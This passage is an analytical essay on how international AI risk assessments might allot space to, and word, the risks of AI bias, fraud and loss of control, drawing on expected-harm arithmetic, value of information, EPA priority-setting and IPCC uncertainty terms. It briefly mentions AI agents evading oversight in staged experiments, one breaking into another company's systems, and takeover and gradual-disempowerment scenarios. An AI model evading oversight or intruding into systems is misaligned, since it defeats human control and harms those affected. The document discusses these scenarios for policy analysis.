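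The period over which losses are counted is also ambiguous. The experts rated harm over five years, but Saeri and colleagues took the losses that prompted the change from annual estimates. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures only. An expert who judged each year separately would find no level on the scale for that loss, while one who added up five years would reach $100 billion and call it catastrophic. Bias could therefore move up or down the ranking even if the experts agreed on the facts.

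### What fraud costs

Fraud has the same problem, although it ought to be the easiest of the three risks to measure in money. If the losses Americans report to the FBI from cyber-enabled crime stayed at their 2025 level of nearly $21 billion a year, they would total about $105 billion over five years, just above the catastrophic boundary. Digital Watch's *Generative AI fuels surge in online fraud risks in 2026* reports that consumers told the Federal Trade Commission of $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The two totals probably include many of the same victims, so they should not be added together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds* also reports that scams have become more frequent and more severe in many countries.

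None of these totals measures the losses that would not have happened without AI. A victim may never learn that a voice was cloned or that a program wrote the messages. Even a complete count of scams that used AI would overstate the losses it caused, because many of those scams would have succeeded without it, as similar scams did before voice cloning existed. If AI caused a tenth of the losses reported to the FBI, that would be about $2 billion a year, and if it caused half, about $10 billion. Unreported losses would raise both figures.

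Forecasts do not settle how much AI adds to fraud losses. *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the credit-checking company Experian warned in January 2026 that AI-powered scams would surge during the year. Experian also sells fraud protection. Putting $21 billion into the formula would treat every internet scam as an AI risk, so writers should present that total as an upper limit on what AI could have added to reported losses.

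Bias raises the same question about what to compare the harm with. An expert in the Delphi study gave the example of a formula that overestimated kidney function in some groups of patients, who were less likely to get a transplant as a result. The expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. If the alternative is a blood test that many of the same patients could not afford, much of the harm would have occurred without the formula. The second count is more useful for an assessment, but it requires guessing what would have happened if nobody had adopted the system.

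### Lives, rights and money

Many people would reject the whole calculation because they believe a wrongful conviction or a lost vote has no price. The Delphi scale shows the problems with measuring different harms in a single unit. By treating a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as the same level, its designers implicitly valued a life at $100,000. American regulators generally use more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the scale's financial boundary. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be ranked with more than 100 million deaths, though their scale ranks it with one million.

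The objection is particularly important for bias, where the losses that can be measured in money are often the less serious ones. If writers counted only dollars, they would rank a small theft from a rich man above an unfair parole decision. Lawmakers do not always calculate this way, and the AI Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, whatever the costs and benefits in a particular case.

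Anyone who divides a limited number of pages is already trading these harms against each other, and an explicit rate is easier to criticise than a hidden one, but this doesn't show that any particular rate is right. Writers could instead keep lives, money and rights in separate columns and rank one risk above another only when it is worse in every column. This would not settle how to rank the three test risks. Fraud probably costs more money than bias, but bias does more damage to people's rights, so neither would rank above the other. Loss of control could be worse than both in all three columns if it happened, but its probability would still be in dispute. The columns would at least show a minister which part of the ranking comes from evidence and which from values.

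### When a tiny probability decides everything

The invented example made loss of control only 100 times worse than fraud, but a real catastrophe could be much worse. At $10 million a life, the death of a tenth of the world's population would equal about $8 quadrillion, roughly 78,000 times the $105 billion that Americans would report losing to cyber-enabled crime over five years. The expected harm of such a catastrophe would therefore exceed that of fraud if its probability were above about 1 in 78,000, or 0.0013%. The lowest median in the 2026 expert survey, for 2030 with slow progress, was 0.08%. Even if only a tenth of that came from loss of control, with the rest from misuse and accidents, loss of control would rank first, with about six times the expected harm of fraud.

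An editor who allotted space in proportion to expected harm would then give nearly the whole report to loss of control and a few lines to everything else. Philosophers call this sort of problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of getting it outweighs the loss. By the same reasoning, anyone who described a bad enough outcome could claim the whole report for it, and no evidence could change that.

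The worst outcomes dominate expected harm if probability falls more slowly than harm grows. Suppose each outcome is ten times worse than the one before and five times less likely. Each then contributes twice as much to expected harm as the one before, so the contributions run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If each outcome is instead twenty times less likely, the contributions run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and add up to no more than 2. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate damage might resemble the first case, so that expected losses have no upper bound. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions. Nobody knows which case describes loss of control, because no one has observed enough incidents of different sizes to estimate how fast their frequency falls as harm grows.

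Some people would ignore probabilities below a cut-off, such as 1 in 100,000. This lets them dismiss the mugger's claim, but whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how finely someone divides it. If an analyst split a loss of control with a probability of 1 in 1,000 into 200 equally likely scenarios, each would have a probability of 1 in 200,000, and all of them would be ignored. The cut-off would have to apply to the whole risk, and writers would need to decide what counts as one risk.

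A better reply is that loss of control is not a Pascalian risk on most people's estimates. A chance of 0.38% or 3% is larger than the chance of many things that people reasonably insure against every year. This seems right for people who accept the estimates, but the objection still applies to anyone who thinks they are guesses, because the formula gives an unsupported 1% the same weight as a 1% based on thousands of cases. An exaggerated probability that would matter little for a minor harm becomes decisive when it is multiplied by 800 million deaths.

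Expected harm is therefore a reason to give loss of control serious attention, even for people who think it very unlikely. But it isn't a sensible basis for deciding how many pages to allot, since a ratio of 78,000 to 1 can't be meaningfully converted into page counts.

### Harms that add up

The calculation so far assumes that a catastrophe is a single event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, which most lists treat as ordinary risks.

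Expected harm already addresses part of this worry, because it adds up losses across everyone affected. If AI systems wrongly reject two million job applicants and each loses £1,000, the total is £2 billion, even though no single rejection would appear in a register of disasters. Writers who rank risks by severity alone are more likely to miss this harm. British officials avoid the problem partly by classing AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that they assess separately from emergencies such as floods.

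Harms are harder to weigh when they make each other worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that fraud causes 100 units of harm and bias 20 when each occurs alone. When both occur, scams lead people to distrust calls from officials, and biased systems lead some groups to distrust the officials themselves. Fewer people then follow instructions in a real emergency, and the total harm is 300 units instead of 120. An editor who calculates each risk separately leaves out the extra 180 units, which arise only when both occur.

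The formula could include the combination as a separate outcome with its own probability and severity, but nobody knows either number. Kasirzadeh describes a plausible scenario without estimating them. A writer could make almost any combination of harms end in collapse, just as a writer can invent a terrible worst case for any single risk. Writers could treat combinations as the climate panel treats ice sheets, by describing the mechanism, giving whatever evidence there is for each step, and stating their low confidence next to it.

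Accumulation also blurs the line between the three test risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and companies largely because these institutions need their work, spending and consent. If AI replaces these one at a time, people could lose control over their societies without any AI system disobeying an order. Evidence of this kind of loss of control would come from research on jobs, markets and automated decisions. A chapter on biased hiring software might contain some of it, such as how often employers let the software make the final decision.

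## Weighting by relevance to decisions

Governments commission assessments to help them make decisions, so writers could give the most space to whatever would most improve those decisions. Evidence, probability and severity describe the risk, but they don't account for what readers already know or whether they can act on the information. By this principle, a page on even a serious risk is wasted if it cannot change what anyone does.

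### What it is worth to know

Ronald Howard, an American engineer who helped to found decision analysis, worked out the mathematics in a 1966 paper called *Information Value Theory*. He defined the value of information as the expected result of deciding after learning something, minus the expected result of deciding now. Suppose a decision-maker can choose among several actions *a*, the facts may turn out in several ways *i*, each with a probability *p*ᵢ, and *u* is the result of an action given the facts. Then

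value of information = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ maxₐ *u*(*a*, *i*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *u*(*a*, *i*).

In the first half of the formula, the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the best action for them, while in the second half she must pick one action before knowing the facts. If the same action is best in every case, the two halves are equal and the information has no value.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. On his figures, learning the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs.

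### Three safeguards

Suppose a government can buy one safeguard against each of the three test risks, and each safeguard halves the harm. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Yearly harm | What the safeguard saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100, and at least 80 on any plausible estimate | 50, and at least 40 | 30 |
| Bias | 10 or 30, equally likely | 5 or 15 | 12 |
| Loss of control | 10,000, with a probability of 0.1% or 5%, equally likely | 5 or 250 | 30 |

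The fraud safeguard saves more than it costs even on the lowest estimate, so the government should buy it now. Further research into the size of the harm would not change that choice, so it has no value for this decision.

For bias, the government expects the safeguard to save (5 + 15) ÷ 2 = 10. The safeguard costs 12, so the government does not buy it and gains nothing. If the government could learn the true harm first, it would buy the safeguard when the harm was 30, gaining 15 − 12 = 3, and would still not buy it when the harm was 10. The two cases are equally likely, so the information is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

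For loss of control, the expected saving is (5 + 250) ÷ 2, or 127.5. The government buys the safeguard and expects to gain 127.5 − 30, or 97.5. If it learned the probability before deciding, it would buy at 5%, gaining 250 − 30, or 220, and not at 0.1%. Its expected gain would then be 0.5 × 220, or 110. The information is therefore worth 110 − 97.5, or 12.5.

Loss of control therefore ranks first, bias second and fraud third. Ranking by expected harm on the same figures would put fraud (100) ahead of bias (20), with loss of control (255) still first.

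Weighting by the value of information also keeps an enormous harm from dominating the report. For a yes-or-no choice like these, information can never be worth more than the safeguard costs. A government that would buy the safeguard anyway can at most save the price of something it didn't need. A government that would not buy it must expect it to save less than its price, and information cannot be worth more than that expected saving. If loss of control were a thousand times worse in this example, the safeguard would save at least 5,000, so the government should buy it immediately and information about the probability would be worth nothing.

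The ranking also depends on what the reader can do. Suppose the only safeguard against loss of control is a rule that developers must follow, and the reader governs a country with no developers. That government cannot impose the rule whichever probability is correct, so learning the true probability is worth 0 to it, and bias ranks first.

### A page is not a research grant

These figures measure the value of learning the true probability, which no assessment can establish. Its writers can only report what researchers have found so far, and a government will not be able to tell from those findings whether the probability is 0.1% or 5%.

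Imperfect information can reverse the order. Suppose a study of each risk gives the right answer four times in five. If the study of loss of control points to 0.1%, there is still a 20% chance that the true figure is 5%, so the expected saving is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 5, or 54. That exceeds the safeguard's cost of 30, so the government buys it whatever the study finds, and the study is worth nothing. If the study of bias points to the larger harm, the expected saving rises to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5, or 13, which is 1 more than the safeguard's cost of 12. The chance of that finding is 0.5, so the study is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and bias now ranks ahead of loss of control.

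However, a page can be valuable even if it contains nothing new to researchers. A government that believes fraud does only 40 units of harm a year expects the safeguard to save 20 and does not buy it. If half a page in an assessment corrects the figure to 100, the government buys the safeguard and gains 20, which is more than any of the information in the original example was worth. Writers who drop a risk because experts have settled the question assume that ministers have heard the answer. To apply the principle properly, they need to know what their readers believe as well as what researchers know.

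### Size against what can be done

Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar choice in the 1980s. About 75 managers and experts spent nine months ranking 31 environmental problems by size, and the agency published the results as *Unfinished Business* (EPA, 1987). Morgenstern (1987), who headed the office responsible, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. The experts ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature and damage to things like buildings and views. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four.

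The experts deliberately left out how easily each risk could be controlled, which made the work manageable. According to Morgenstern, the omission also made the project less threatening to participants, because nobody could turn the ranking directly into a budget.

The ranking did not match the agency's spending very well. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked high for health risk but got little attention, while hazardous waste sites ranked medium or low and got a great deal. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates.

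Morgenstern warned that this mismatch was not necessarily a mistake. Some risks, such as industrial pollution of rivers, were small because the agency worked hard to control them, and they might grow again if it stopped. Writers who rank AI risks by their current size could overlook this. If banks' checks are limiting losses from cloned voices, a short section on fraud might lead a government to relax those checks.

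Ranking by size can also mislead people about where money would do most good. In the opening chapter of *Worst Things First* (Finkel and Golding, 2014), a collection of papers from a 1992 conference, Adam Finkel repeats a comparison from *Fortune* magazine. The United States was spending at least $6 billion a year cleaning up hazardous waste sites, which probably caused fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year. It was spending about $100 million a year on radon, which might cause as many as 20,000. That is $12 million per death for waste and $5,000 per death for radon, which seems a compelling reason to move money to radon.

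But the calculation divides the money by the deaths each hazard causes, when what matters is how many deaths the money prevents. Most radon is in private houses, where the owner has to test for it and pay for the repair, and the agency had no clear legal authority over indoor air. Another $100 million might have saved many lives, or it might have gone mostly to leaflets and saved few, and nobody could tell which from *Fortune*'s figures.

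Three years after *Unfinished Business*, EPA's outside scientific advisers proposed a different criterion. *Reducing Risk* (1990) recommended that the agency target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". The advisers acknowledged that policy recommendations were outside their usual role, and explained that the head of the agency had asked for them.

The agency could not fully follow this advice. Congress's auditors at the GAO found that about a dozen environmental laws, each with its own standards, left the agency little flexibility to set priorities by risk. A ranking was therefore less useful to the agency's planners than to Congress, which could change the laws.

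Some people at the 1992 conference objected to ranking problems at all. Resources for the Future, the research institute that organised it, listed their objections, including the difficulty of comparing "cancers and whales" and the possibility that the country needed solutions more than another list of problems. The second objection applies to the example of the three safeguards, where information about the size of fraud was worth nothing but information about how to stop it might be worth a lot.

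Suppose a second safeguard against fraud also costs 30, and the government can use only one of the two. The new one is equally likely to cut the harm by 80 or by 20. Its average reduction is 50, the same as the old one's, so a government deciding now expects to gain 20 from either. If it could first learn which figure was right, it would use the new safeguard if the figure was 80, for a gain of 50, and the old one otherwise, for a gain of 20. The average gain would be 35, so the information is worth 15, more than the 12.5 for loss of control.

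Fraud therefore moves from last place to first, although the harm has not changed. Some questions about a risk are more relevant to decisions than others, so writers who rank whole risks by relevance will probably miss the most useful pages. For example, a police force doesn't need ten more pages of evidence that voice cloning works, but two pages on which checks stop the payments might help it a great deal.

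### Easy to reduce, neglected, or relevant

A risk's relevance to decisions is different from how easy it is to reduce or how neglected it is, though people often confuse these three reasons for caring about a risk. A risk is easy to reduce if a safeguard prevents a lot of harm for its cost. The hypothetical safeguard against fraud does this, which is why more information about the size of fraud was worth nothing.

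A risk is neglected if few people work on it. Morgenstern thought the agency should probably spend more on large, neglected problems, because the first efforts on any problem tend to achieve the most. He suggested starting with research, public education and new laws, but admitted that nobody had done the analysis to support this. The same reasoning applies to the pages of an assessment, since a minister who has never heard of a risk learns more from the first page about it than from the tenth. But people may neglect a risk because it is tiny or because nobody can do anything about it, and then more pages on it would not change any decisions.

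Information about a subject that already gets a lot of attention can still be highly relevant to decisions. Bias in hiring is one such subject, and New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Good evidence on whether these audits reduce discrimination could change that law and the decisions of other governments considering similar laws.

### Whose decisions count

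The calculations so far assumed a single reader, but an international assessment must inform nearly two hundred governments, each with many departments. The table gives a rough guess at how three departments would rank the test risks.

| Reader | A decision it might face | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Whether banks must refund victims of voice scams | Fraud, bias in lending, loss of control |
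| Regulator in a country with leading AI developers | Whether to require safety tests before release | Loss of control, bias, fraud |
| Government of a country without AI developers | Whether to buy a foreign system to process benefit claims | Bias, fraud, loss of control |

Few countries are in the regulator's position. According to the United Nations report, the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

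Information about loss of control is still useful to governments with no AI developers in their countries. They can make sure that their hospitals and power stations can run without AI, or press other countries for a treaty. These measures depend less on the details of how an agent might evade its developer, so such a government may need two pages on the subject where a regulator that oversees developers needs ten.

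Writers could add up the value for all their readers, but they would have to decide how much each reader counts. Suppose the original example involved ten governments, only one of which has developers. Information about bias is worth 1.5 to each government, or 15 in total. Information about loss of control is worth 12.5 to the government with developers and nothing to the other nine. Bias ranks first if all ten count equally, but loss of control ranks first if the report is for the one government that can act on it.

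The government with developers could also count the harm to the other nine countries. If its safeguard protected all ten equally, it would save 50 even at the lower probability, more than its cost of 30. The government should then buy the safeguard without waiting, and more information about the probability would be worth nothing. The writers cannot calculate which readers matter, or whether a government ought to care about people abroad. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation what's the problem?* similarly argues that when regulators select and rank risks, they make "inescapably normative and political choices".

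Developing countries noticed this problem early in the history of the climate panel, which at first debated responses to climate change as well as the science. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), several of these countries feared that Western countries, which dominated the science, would use it to dictate the terms of climate policy. In 1990 governments created a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty, and the panel went back to focusing on scientific assessment. That reduced the panel's influence over the treaty's terms, but someone still had to decide which scientific questions it would answer.

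### Can advisers keep their values out?

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists can advise governments without making moral judgements. Much of the dispute concerns inductive risk, the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas gives the example of research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Carrier (2021) recounts in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* that researchers had to judge whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. If they saw too many, regulators might shut down useful industries, and if they saw too few, the public might be exposed to a poison. Douglas argues that the evidence alone cannot determine how much risk of each error to accept, so researchers have to weigh the consequences.

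Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that this holds only if scientists must give a plain yes or no. They could instead report a range of results, or state what follows from each way of reading the slides, and leave governments to decide how much risk to accept. He points to the IPCC's careful wording. Douglas had anticipated this reply and answered that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz thinks scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a critique of his paper, disputes his use of the IPCC and argues that the panel still has to translate scientific claims for its readers.

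Betz's proposal seems a good way to word a finding, whatever the outcome of that dispute. But it cannot help writers decide whether to include the finding, because it only qualifies the wording of what they have already included. Betz does not really claim that it can. He accepts that values such as relevance to policy can help choose a research question, and denies only that this makes the answer less objective. Carrier also holds that values determine which questions matter, and adds that society, not scientists, should make that choice.

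This creates a difficulty for assessments that promise to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. To calculate how relevant a page is, the writers must list the available safeguards, estimate their costs and work out which ones governments ought to buy. In the invented example, information about fraud was worth nothing because the government should buy the safeguard. Writers who shortened the section on fraud for that reason would be relying on an unstated policy recommendation, which readers who disagreed could not find or challenge.

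Avoiding such judgements altogether also has a drawback. Carrier describes how, in 2001, Germany's Radiation Protection Commission examined whether the science pointed to any harm from mobile phones. The commission would not recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because it regarded the desirable level of protection as a political question. Carrier thinks this refusal made its work of little use to politicians.

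He recommends that advisers present a social goal as an explicit assumption, without endorsing it, and offer several policy packages built on different goals. An AI assessment could adapt this with little extra work. Its writers might state that the findings on loss of control are most useful to a government able to regulate developers, and the findings on bias to a government buying AI for its public services. Each group of readers could then start with the pages meant for it. The writers would still have to decide which groups got their own pages, but readers could at least see that decision.

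### Letting governments choose

If society should decide which questions matter, writers could leave that choice to the governments that commission the report. Governments are also more likely to read the answers to questions they have asked. The climate panel already gives its member governments roughly this role, since they approve each report's outline before scientists write it. The panel went further in its 2001 synthesis report, which it organised as answers to nine questions drawn from governments' submissions, although only some governments helped to frame them.

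Neither AI assessment gives governments this much control. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the Safety Report, and the UN Panel's members had the same discretion within their remit. The scientists have therefore made most of the value judgements about relevance. This protects them from political pressure, but they have no mandate for choices that, in Carrier's view, belong to society.

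People reasonably worry that governments would steer assessments away from unwelcome subjects. In 2014 government delegates removed graphs of emissions by country income group from one of the climate panel's summaries. The graphs stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. That deletion was visible because the graphs were in a draft, but a subject that governments keep out of an outline may never reach a draft. The General Assembly kept autonomous weapons out of the UN Panel's report in this way by restricting the panel to non-military AI, although governments have decisions to make about those weapons.

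Governments can also leave out a subject unintentionally, because they tend to ask about decisions they already expect. When the American experts compared environmental problems in 1987, the public gave global warming a low priority. If a government had let voters choose the topics, it would have asked for pages on chemical waste. Some participants in the 1992 debate nevertheless wanted to give the public equal standing with experts early on, so that a ranking would reflect people's sense of dread and unfairness as well as the number of deaths. Involving the public in this way would be sensible for deciding how much a rejected loan matters compared with a stolen pension, but it would probably be a poor way to discover a risk that hardly anyone has heard of.

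As a compromise, governments could submit the decisions they expect to face over the next few years, and the writers could publish the list and explain which questions they could not answer. The writers could also add subjects that nobody requested and give their reasons. A government that wanted to keep bias or loss of control out of the report would then have to object in public.

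## Why hedging every risk alike follows none of the principles

Whoever decides which risks to cover and how long each section will be, somebody still has to word the findings. Cautious writers might open a summary like this invented one:

> AI systems could treat some groups of people unfairly, which could cause serious harm. Criminals could use AI for fraud, which could cause serious harm. People could lose control of AI systems, which could cause serious harm.

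The passage plainly hedges uniformly, with as much caution about two harms that happen every day as about one that has not happened, though no panel member could object to any of its sentences.

### What readers take from "could"

The argument against the passage has four steps:

1. Readers take a hedge as a sign of how much the writers know.
2. Researchers know much more about some risks than about others.
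3. Readers who see the same hedge on every risk cannot learn of that difference, and may conclude that there isn't one.
4. The passage therefore makes bias and fraud look more doubtful than they are, and it gives neither a probability nor a size for loss of control.

Saying that something "could" happen when it already does is logically correct, because whatever happens is possible, but it misleads people. If a doctor has seen the fracture on an X-ray and tells the patient that the arm could be broken, the patient will go home believing that nobody knows. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by pointing out that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to be as informative as the situation requires. When a speaker makes a weak claim, they assume that she cannot support a stronger one.

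A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a reader expects half the risks in a report to be well documented, and is used to careful writers who put "could" on 90% of their weakly supported claims and 20% of their well-supported ones. When she reads "could", she should lower the chance that a risk is well documented from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. If she knew that this report put "could" on every claim, she would ignore the word and stay at 50%. Because she doesn't, she underestimates how well documented bias and fraud are.

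The second step is hard to dispute, although knowledge varies within each risk as well.

### No principle would produce this passage

Writers who weight risks by evidence would be firmer about claims that studies support better. They would not describe the many experiments on bias in the same words as the few staged tests of AI agents.

Writers who weight risks by probability would not hedge them all alike either. "Could" applies equally to a certainty, such as some AI fraud this year, and to both the lowest and the highest estimates of an AI catastrophe. "Serious" is just as vague about severity, since it covers both a rejected job application and the end of human control over machines. Without a probability and a severity to multiply, readers cannot calculate the expected harm.

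The passage also fails the test of relevance to decisions. If writers would print the same sentences whatever the evidence, readers cannot learn anything about the evidence from them, and their value of information is zero. A minister who had never heard of one of the risks would learn that it exists, but she could also learn that from the table of contents.

Bias, fraud and loss of control differ in how much the writers know about them and how much harm they expect from each, so the same hedged wording does not suit all three.

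The passage becomes more useful if the writers state the evidence, probability and severity of each risk separately:

> Researchers have shown in many experiments that AI systems treat some groups of people unequally, and this is certain to continue this year. A person can lose a job or loan as a result, but nobody knows how many people have. Journalists have reported many cases of criminals using AI for fraud, and more are certain this year. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, but nobody knows how much of that AI caused. People might also lose control of AI systems. AI agents have evaded oversight in staged experiments and once broke into another company's systems, but nobody has permanently lost control of one. Different groups of forecasters give median chances of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that range from 0.38% to 10%. At worst, the harm would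 be permanent and worldwide.

This version is about four times as long, and its range for loss of control is wide because forecasters disagree. But readers can now apply whichever principle they prefer, starting with bias and fraud if they care most about probability, or with loss of control if they care most about severity.

### Why a panel might hedge evenly anyway

Sensible people write passages like the first one, partly because a divided panel may be unable to agree on anything firmer. Bengio and the other experts wrote in the first Safety Report that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about AI's capabilities and risks. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), who criticise vague wording in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, accept that verbal terms can bridge disagreements among authors. If the word "could"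 lets a sceptic and a pessimist keep working on the same text, governments get one assessment instead of two rival ones.

But this helps only where the members disagree. Hardly anyone disputes that criminals use AI for fraud, so a panel can agree on that without a hedge. Members who cannot agree on the probability of loss of control can usually agree on a description of their disagreement, as the first Safety Report's experts did. Members who agree on "could" may also agree less than they seem to, because one may have 0.1% in mind and another 20%. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone understands a vague word as they do.

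Stating how strong the evidence is for each risk does not rank the risks by importance, so writers who feel they have no mandate to rank risks can still do it. If they call one danger proven and another speculative, a government may take that as advice to spend money on the first, but readers may also take equal wording to mean that the risks are equally worrying. Bengio and colleagues handle this better by warning, at the start of their chapter on risks, that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe or requires a policy response, and that the evidence varies considerably between sections. Someone who reads only the summary will miss this warning. The UN Panel's members describe their mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, which would be hard to do in uniform wording.

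The worry about false precision is harder to answer. According to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, most people avoid exact probabilities for this reason, and a reader could easily mistake a figure such as 3% for a measurement. But vague wording can also mislead. Writing that criminals "could" use AI for fraud understates what is known, because they already do. Budescu and colleagues suggest matching the precision of the wording to the precision of the evidence. By that standard, a report should state plainly that AI-enabled fraud happens, and give either a wide range or no number for loss of control.

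### Confidence and likelihood in the climate reports

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer, and with far more authors. In July 2010 a group from the IPCC's three working groups met in California and agreed on common rules for describing uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to distinguish confidence (how sure they are that a finding is valid) from likelihood (how probable an outcome is).

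To judge confidence, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence generally increases with stronger evidence and higher agreement, and authors express it on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Because they have some freedom in choosing the level, two teams might rate the same studies differently, but each must explain in the chapter how it reached its judgement.

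Likelihood has seven terms with fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Confidence and likelihood need separate scales, as a coin toss shows. Someone tossing a fair coin can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone asked about a football match between two teams she has never heard of might also say 50%, but only because she knows nothing about them. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" for that kind of ignorance. Authors should normally have high or very high confidence before they attach a likelihood term to an event.

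Two other rules would be enough to end the uniform hedging in the invented passage. Authors may state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, if the evidence is overwhelming. They should present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and explain why. The second rule also addresses the fear that ministers will ignore loss of control if an assessment labels it "low confidence". The climate panel put its low-confidence warning of a two-metre sea-level rise in the summary, and that warning is more useful to a minister than "could be serious".

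The table applies the rules to two claims about each test risk. The ratings are only one plausible reading of the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models treat groups of people unequally | Robust | High | Statement of fact |
| Biased AI has cost very many people a job | Limited | Medium | Low confidence, with reasons |
| Criminals use AI for fraud | Robust | High | Statement of fact |
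| AI has greatly increased total losses from fraud | Limited | Medium | Low confidence, with reasons |
| AI agents sometimes evade oversight in experiments | Medium | High | High confidence |
| People will permanently lose control of AI by 2100 | Limited | Low | The two ratings only, with no likelihood term |

The evidence that bias and fraud cause harm is much stronger than the evidence for how much harm they cause. One hedge per risk would therefore still be too coarse, and writers need to hedge each claim separately.

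The guidance also helps with risks that depend on a chain of events. If one finding is conditional on another, authors should consider rating them separately, because they may be unsure about the cause but quite sure of the effect it would have. Bengio and colleagues write that for a loss of control, AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. A panel might agree that the harm would be extreme if all three conditions held, and report separately that its members disagree about whether they ever will.

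Calibrated terms do not end the bargaining, and government delegates sometimes use them as a diplomatic tool when they approve the climate panel's summaries. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. If a divided AI panel did this, it would have a record of its members' real range of views before anyone proposed "could" as a compromise.

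### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Defined terms help only if readers understand them as defined. To test this, Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the 2007 climate report, a few of them reworded. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought consistent with the sentence.

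The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first had no guidance, and the second could click a button to open the climate panel's table of terms. The other two saw a numerical range next to each term in the sentence. The third group saw the official range, and the fourth saw a narrower one. The table compares the median estimates of the first two groups, who saw only words in the sentences, with those of the last two, who also saw numbers.

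| Term | Official meaning | Median, words only | Median, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People interpreted the probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean about one in three. A quarter of the participants thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. When numbers appeared next to the words, the share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

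A table elsewhere in the report helped much less. About 14% of the ranges that volunteers with access to it gave for these four terms lay wholly within the official limits, compared with 6% in the group without guidance. Readers did respond to more precise ranges in the sentence itself. When it gave the narrower ranges, 39% of readers' own ranges fell within the official limits, compared with 22% when it gave the official ranges.

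Volunteers from one university, most of them students, may not read such statements as ministers do, but a much larger study found the same tendency. Budescu reports that he and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

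Even when participants could see the figures, only about 40% gave answers that matched the official definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net, a news site on science and development. Budescu told the reporters that some people's own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their estimates.

Budescu recommended that the climate panel print a numerical range with every likelihood term and redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. He and other researchers based new definitions on how Americans said they used the terms, then rescored answers that Australian and British participants had already given. About 40% of the answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. The participants understood the sentences no better, since only the definitions had changed, but authors who adopted the new definitions would choose words closer to what their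 readers understand.

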